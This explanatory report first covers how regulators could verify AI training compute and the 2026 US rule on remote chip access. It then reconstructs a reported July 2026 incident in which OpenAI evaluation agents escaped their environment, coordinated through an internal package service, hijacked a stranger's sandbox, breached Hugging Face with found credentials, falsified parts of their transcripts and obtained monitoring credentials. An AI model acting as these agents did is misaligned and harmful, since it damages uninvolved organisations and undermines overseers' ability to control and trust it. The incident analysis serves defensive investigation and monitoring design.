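If 10,000 chips each draw 700 watts for 30 days, they use about 5,000 megawatt-hours, or 1.8 × 10^13 joules. At 5.65 × 10^11 operations per joule, this gives 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, the same as the estimate from Brack's bill. The number of operations per joule is difficult to establish because it varies with the type of calculation, the amount of data moving to and from memory, the chip's clock speed and the weather. Baker and colleagues cite Meta's observation that the speed of its Llama 3 training varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day. They think a verifier could estimate the compute with small errors for a known type of workload, but the same electricity could support different amounts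 of work for different types of workload.

A power meter for the whole building is easy to install, but it also measures cooling and other equipment. Measuring each chip's power precisely may require altering the servers. The verifier also has to rule out hidden cables and generators.

Network taps copy a random sample of the data that passes between servers, and sometimes between chips. Software then compares the sample with what the declared workload should have produced. The comparison could expose a run that used the expected amount of power for an undeclared purpose. But a device that reads a developer's internal traffic would also be well suited to espionage. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides approve the design, inspect the devices and physically limit what information can leave.

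Metering on the chip could be the most precise method, since the chip can count its own operations or sign a record of the code and data it used. But it relies on the same kind of hardware security as attestation, and the chip's owner may be the one under suspicion. Baker and colleagues are sceptical of the security of current chips. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of these security technologies, and manufacturers often can't repair a hardware flaw after sale. If the chips had to be replaced, four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

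| Method | Main source of error | What the verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hour count | Utilisation, which can easily change the result by a factor of two | The provider's records, or meters and cameras that show when the servers were running |
| Power sensors | Operations per joule, which depend on the workload and conditions | That nobody has tampered with the sensors or brought in unmetered power |
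| Network taps | Immature software for matching traffic to a declared workload | That the taps see a fair sample and nobody has altered them |
| On-chip metering | Very little, if the chip is secure | The chip's designer and manufacturer, and its resistance to its owner |

Baker and colleagues conclude that, without much more research and testing, someone could probably get around all the chip and sensor methods. Counting chip-hours is the only one of the four methods that a regulator could use widely today. Combining methods would help, because a developer would then have to falsify the bills, power readings and traffic so that they all matched.

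All four assume that the verifier knows where the chips are. A secret data centre would be missing from the account, so finding it requires other evidence, such as tracking chips from the factory. Malaysia may soon have some of the necessary data. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. An unexplained mismatch between the two would be a reason to visit the data centre.

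### The law at the end of November 2026

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required a model's developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. The Act does not require Velden, Osmer or Kestle to report their customers' chip-hours, so the Commission has no routine second source for checking Brack's figure.

The United States came closer to requiring compute providers to report. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that US cloud companies and their foreign resellers verify the identity of all foreign customers and report those who trained models with more than 10^26 operations. The reporting requirement relied on President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The identity checks also relied on an order that Trump issued in 2021, but the proposal does not appear to have become a final rule.

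In November 2026, the government acted through export controls instead. US rules already barred Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips, but those companies could apparently rent the same chips in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers as data centres there began selling computing power to China. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control agency, announced a rule to stop companies from getting around the chip restrictions this way. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the rule took effect on 19 November.

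The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives certain companies access to more than 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", a measure of peak speed. These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or certain other countries. The Vanguard USA, relaying TechCrunch, puts the limit at about 750 H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, 750 chips would need around 13 months to reach 10^25 FLOP, so the limit is fairly strict for training a large model. Because the limit applies to capacity, a customer can't avoid it by renting for shorter periods.

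The rule also addresses some of Brack's tricks. It covers access through intermediaries and adds together "linked data centers" that share computing resources or workloads, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Chip exporters are expected to keep records of a foreign data centre's customer checks, including who directly or indirectly owns the customers. If the data centre can't provide enough information, the exporter has to resolve the matter before going ahead.

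The rule would still be hard to apply to a well-disguised split. If a Chinese developer rented 700 chips from each of ten unrelated companies, it could reach 10^25 FLOP in about six weeks. The data centres would count as linked if they shared the workload, but each operator would see only its own 700 chips, and the rule does not create a central register for adding them up.

The legal basis is also open to challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that export rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed new powers. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives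 passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* reported in mid-November that the Senate had not yet passed the bill. The rule is interim, and public comments are open until 19 January 2027. Operators already serving the restricted companies have 90 days from the rule's effective date to get a licence.

None of this is compute reporting for safety. A US or European company can rent 10,000 chips without coming under the new control, however dangerous the model it trains. The rule does show that a government is willing to ask data centres who owns their customers. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) describes this as a duty to identify end users. Under a safety rule, a government could ask the same question about more customers.

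### Efficiency, private clusters and secrecy

A compute threshold becomes less useful as developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer operations. If the compute required halved every year, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take 2.5 × 10^24 in two years. Brack could then train it at a single provider without setting off a 50 per cent warning. Egan and Heim therefore want the government to review the threshold regularly. But a lower threshold would cover more customers, many of them harmless, and weaken the argument that the burden is small. They also accept that some specialised models that could help design chemical or biological weapons need little compute, and no workable threshold would cover those.

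Privately owned clusters pose a different problem because no one is billed for using them. Since several leading developers train on their own chips or through a close partner, the largest training runs may have the least independent evidence. Biden's order required owners to report clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, about 100,000 H100s at peak speed. Brack's 10,000 chips would have been far below that threshold, and Heim and colleagues acknowledged that it would miss some clusters capable of training leading models. They suggest direct inspections and protection for whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues propose that many employees routinely visit a verifier's office, so that an employer can't tell which of them reported something.

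Commercial secrecy is a strong objection to the more detailed checks. A large order for chips can reveal when a developer plans to train its next model, and some compute providers develop competing models. A regulator could reduce the harm by asking only for chip-hours above a certain size and keeping the figures confidential. Repeating parts of a training run requires far more information, since the verifier needs the code, the data and the unfinished model. Baker and colleagues suggest doing this on a small cluster where the verifier supplies and guards the chips, while the developer supervises their use and controls what information leaves the room. This may be worth the trouble for a treaty between rival states. For a company of Brack's size, a regulator could start with the chip-hours and ask for the rest only if the total didn't match what the company had declared.

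## Reconstructing an incident: OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could find and exploit security flaws. Some of the agents got out of their isolated environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to. The two companies had an enormous amount of evidence between them, but they did not realise they were investigating the same event until a week after the intrusion ended.

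The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, some of which are impossible to solve as intended. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages without permission and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. OpenAI gave them access to some of its records.

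### Who held the evidence

The evidence was in at least five places. The agents could install software only through an internal package service, a copy of Artifactory that OpenAI ran for its research systems. They found they could also use it to leave each other messages. They took over a sandbox (an isolated environment for running code) that belonged to a customer of the cloud company Modal. They also kept files in a stranger's account at an outside storage service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1 in its technical report.

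| Place | What was there | Whom it pointed to |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research systems | Security alerts, and transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions | The evaluation and the individual agent |
| OpenAI's package service | About 20 million files and folders, including the agents' messages | A credential that many workloads shared, or names the agents had chosen |
| The Modal customer's sandbox | Probably logs of the agents' commands | The customer, who was a victim |
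| The Organization 1 account | Files the agents had left, including Hugging Face credentials | The account's owner, another victim |
| Hugging Face | Security data and a list of the credentials the intruder had touched | Hugging Face's own users and services |

Hugging Face's most detailed evidence seems to have come from outside its own systems. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, by skybrian, quotes the company as saying that it reconstructed the attack from the agent's logs on a code sandbox, presumably the one at Modal. The reconstruction begins on 9 July, two days before the agents got into Hugging Face. According to daily figures in noze's company blog post, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 4,914 of the roughly 17,600 actions took place on 9 and 10 July. If those figures are right, more than a quarter of the reconstructed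 actions came before the break-in, and Hugging Face's server logs alone would probably have missed most of those.

Hugging Face could trace the attack back one step, to a Modal customer's sandbox. On 13 July it asked Modal to lock the agents out of the sandbox. But the customer was also a victim, so identifying the customer didn't identify the attacker.

### From the first alert to publication

| Date | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
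|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to an ExploitGym run but let it continue | |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that an intruder has administrator access to the package service, and take it offline | |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume | |
| 11–13 July | Evaluations continue | Agents enter production systems; the company cuts off their access on 13 July |
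| 16 July | | The company publishes a disclosure with the attacker unknown |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intruder reached its data | |
| 19 July | A new alert leads responders to an ExploitGym run, and they start shutting the runs down | |
| 20 July | Responders find Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contact the company | The company has already replaced two of them |
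| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were involved | |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) stated that an autonomous agent system had carried out the intrusion and that the company didn't know which model the system used. Hugging Face had also reported the attack to law enforcement. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, OpenAI's announcement came five days later. OpenAI (2026) promised a full technical report in the announcement and published it on 26 August.

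The alert on 19 July concerned OpenAI's own infrastructure, and at first nothing connected it with Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials OpenAI had found. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), this request was how OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible: Hugging Face had already revoked the credentials because the attacker had used them. Hugging Face also recognised the hostname of OpenAI's package service and the same Organization 1 account from its own investigation.

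The two credentials alone would have been fairly weak evidence, because the agents used some credentials that people had accidentally left on the public web, and a second intruder could have found the same ones. OpenAI writes only that the match meant the companies might be investigating the same incident. The hostname and the storage account were much rarer details, and it is hard to imagine all three matching by chance.

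The companies had already been in touch on 17 July (16 July according to Willison, who worked from an OpenAI conference talk). If Hugging Face had sent OpenAI its list of suspicious hostnames and accounts then, OpenAI might have made the link three days earlier. It is unclear from the published reports when Hugging Face noticed the hostname or whether it was recognisably OpenAI's. Some agents had also contacted Hugging Face directly from an OpenAI server, but OpenAI was a customer, so traffic from its addresses would not have looked strange.

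### Why the earlier alerts did not help

The alerts of 27 June and 5 July came before the attack on Hugging Face, so they couldn't have identified the attacker. But OpenAI could have used them to decide where to look when Hugging Face published its disclosure.

On 27 June, the responders correctly identified that agents in an ExploitGym run were using the package service as a message board and as a route through the network. But the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, OpenAI treated the problem mainly as a security flaw. It took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the vulnerable functions and told the software's developer. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand its significance. The evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the agents were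 back on the public internet the next day.

The responders already knew which evaluation was responsible, so better logs would not have solved this. The problem was that there was no rule for when strange behaviour by a model had to be reported to someone with the authority to stop it. OpenAI is now writing such rules, and it expects staff to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It made this judgement in hindsight, and the METR and Redwood investigation did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards.

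Hugging Face also had an alerting problem. The agents moved through its systems over a weekend, and the company afterwards changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

### A credential that many workloads shared

OpenAI had deliberately given many research workloads the same credential for the package service, since they all needed to install software. The credential therefore showed only that a request came from one of these workloads.

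Under the weighting used earlier for linking accounts, a credential that all *N* workloads share has a weight of

log₂(N / N) = log₂(1) = 0

The credential could help distinguish the research workloads from an outsider, but not from each other. It also prevented anyone from locking out one misbehaving agent without locking out the rest.

After the 5 July incident, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads. According to Willison, the messaging function that agents used on the rebuilt service required no login. Investigators therefore had to identify agents by the names the agents gave themselves, and agents sometimes impersonated one another. By the end of 13 July, 19 agents had published keys so that others could verify their signatures, but they had signed only about 430 of the more than 70,000 messages and files.

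Wijk and colleagues traced messages to agents by searching the agents' transcripts for the action that produced each message. In a random sample of 100 messages, they found the exact action for 93 and the likely agent for another six. They could do this because OpenAI had kept the transcripts. Hugging Face had no such record, and its later timeline describes the attacker as "an autonomous AI agent", whereas Wijk and colleagues counted about 700 agents.

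Giving every agent a separate credential would have made this much easier, but it would not have established who gave each agent its task. OpenAI had told the agents to complete ExploitGym exercises, and they then gave one another new assignments. One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments while it was active, and in a sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that could be traced back to it. A signed delegation from OpenAI would have named the original task but not the later assignments, unless the agents had been required to sign those too.

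### Usage without a customer

The agents ran on OpenAI's own infrastructure, in a test that no customer had ordered or paid for. OpenAI had no customer identity to check, nobody had an invoice to dispute, and no outside company had a copy of the requests to the model.

The safeguards OpenAI applies to customers were also missing. OpenAI had turned off the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests because the test was meant to measure everything the models could do. Its monitoring of models' reasoning had focused on employees' use of coding agents, not on research workloads. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that a review system it offers to customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it examined.

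OpenAI could set up each internal evaluation as it would a customer, with its own account, named owner, credentials and spending limit. Responders could then see who was in charge of a run and stop it without affecting others. This would be quite cheap, but it would not have prevented the decision on 27 June to let the run continue.

### Records that the agents could reach

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. The two reports may describe different logs, but neither explains the discrepancy.

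An agent should not be able to write or change the log that records what it did. A separate system should record each action from outside the agent's machine and immediately send the entry to storage for which the agent has no credential. OpenAI's setup partly worked this way. Agents edited log files on their own machines, but the edits did not affect the transcripts, which OpenAI recorded separately.

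The messages on the package service were less well protected. OpenAI copied them on 20 July, a week after agents gained administrator access to the service. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try to delete or edit messages but never saw an attempt succeed. However, they had no transcripts from the agents that broke into OpenAI's infrastructure on 19 July. They think it unlikely that agents materially altered the messages but can't rule it out. If each write had also been recorded in a separate log, forward-secure logging would have protected the entries made before a break-in.

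On 19 July, agents also obtained credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool, which put the monitoring system itself at risk. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used the credentials.

### What the outside investigators could check

Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free model credits. OpenAI set the period they could investigate, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with them on seven questions. The extent of the security breach and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation were out of scope. They interviewed nine researchers and could request data, but they had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and could not run the research model behind most of the attack.

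OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of its scope and terms. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that they did not want to discourage AI companies from inviting investigators in future and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

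On the first two visits, they received about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Later checks suggested that these covered only about 30 per cent of the agents' activity in the attack. For the third visit, OpenAI searched for every agent that had used the main message board, which brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts. Wijk and colleagues believe that the agents in this set wrote well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. They sampled 100 messages and did not find the writer of one, which is also consistent with a share of about 95 per cent.

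Some activity is still missing. Many transcripts lack short periods because the agents' environments were reset, and others seem to end early, so Wijk and colleagues estimate that the transcripts cover slightly over 90 per cent of message-board activity. They saw only one transcript from before 6 July. OpenAI says it preserved the old package service's storage, but the investigators saw none of the messages from 26 June to 6 July. Hugging Face's record also has gaps. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company describing the 17,600 actions in its record as those "that we were able to recover".

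The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so Wijk and colleagues had to reconstruct them. They looked for points where an agent had seen the real time, for example in a reply from a web server, and assumed that the steps between two such points were evenly spaced. If there were *n* steps between times t₁ and t₂, they estimated the time of step *k* as

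t = t₁ + (k / n) × (t₂ − t₁)

An agent that saw 14:00, took 40 steps and then saw 14:20 would have reached step 10 at about 14:05. To test the method, they hid about 139,000 known times and estimated each from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8 per cent of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was wrong by about nine hours. Known times tend to occur close together, so the test is weak evidence of the method's accuracy over long stretches without one.

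Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, and the investigators also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to do most of the reading. It missed data, made poor judgements, and often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Wijk and colleagues checked what they could, but they can't rule out that it deliberately misled them.

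Hugging Face also used AI to analyse its evidence. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the attack data, so it ran GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, on its own machines. This kept the stolen credentials inside the company, and Hugging Face says the work took hours instead of days. An inquiry could give the same records to two models from unrelated developers and compare their answers, although both models might make the same mistakes.

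### A procedure for the next inquiry

The procedure below is inferred from this incident and untested as a whole. It assumes that several companies each have part of the evidence and that the attacker is unknown.

1. Preserve the evidence. Before wiping or rebuilding a machine, copy its disk, its logs and the contents of any shared service. Suspend automatic deletion and ask other companies that may be involved to do the same.
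2. Fix checkpoints. Hash every copy, sign the list of hashes and give it to someone outside the affected companies. Nobody can then change the copies unnoticed, although this can't reveal changes made earlier.
3. Align clocks. Convert all times to UTC and find events that two companies both recorded, such as file uploads. The median difference between their times is a reasonable estimate of how far apart the clocks are. Keep the original times and give a margin of error for any that are reconstructed.
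4. Join identifiers. Compare credentials, hostnames, accounts and file hashes across companies, giving most weight to rare ones. Record whether a credential was public, because two unrelated intruders could then have had it.
5. Seek independent copies. Ask for records from companies that the suspect did not control, including cloud and storage providers. Signed receipts would help if the companies had exchanged them.
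6. Grade confidence. Assess separately which organisation was responsible, which agents took part, what they did and why.

| Step | What happened in this case | Would it have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve | OpenAI found the link in files it had saved from the Organization 1 account | Yes, it did |
| Fix checkpoints | OpenAI copied the messages only after agents had administrator access | An earlier checkpoint would have shown whether anyone changed older messages; it is conjecture that anyone did |
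| Align clocks | Investigators had to reconstruct the times of actions | Yes, recorded times would have saved work and removed some large errors |
| Join identifiers | Matching credentials, a hostname and an account connected the two investigations | Yes, it did; an earlier link on 17 July is conjecture |
| Seek independent copies | Hugging Face had a log of the attack before it knew that OpenAI was involved | Yes, it did; what the Modal customer or the storage service could add is conjecture |
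| Grade confidence | Wijk and colleagues stated the limits of most of their findings | It makes the findings easier to use; a faster or better response is conjecture |

Step 5 matters because the published investigations are not fully independent. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's 23-page report, and Wijk and colleagues relied on both companies for some technical details. Hugging Face's disclosure of 16 July is especially valuable because the company wrote it before it knew who the attacker was.

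On the evidence published so far, the main findings could be graded like this:

| Finding | Main evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face's earlier log, the matching identifiers, and OpenAI's transcripts and admission | Very high |
| About 700 agents took part | GPT-5.6 Sol's reading of about 1,300 transcripts, with limited human checks | Moderate |
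| The agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored | The agents' recorded reasoning; Hugging Face had inferred that they wanted to steal the answers | Moderate |
| Nobody altered the stored messages before OpenAI copied them | No sign of a successful attempt, but no earlier copy for comparison | Fairly low |
| The reports cover every outside organisation affected | Mostly OpenAI's own investigation | Fairly low |

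Details within a well-supported finding may need their own grades. OpenAI and the outside investigators agree, to within a minute or so, that an agent found working Hugging Face credentials at about 09:40 UTC on 10 July. But OpenAI counts 14 credentials, and Wijk and colleagues count two.
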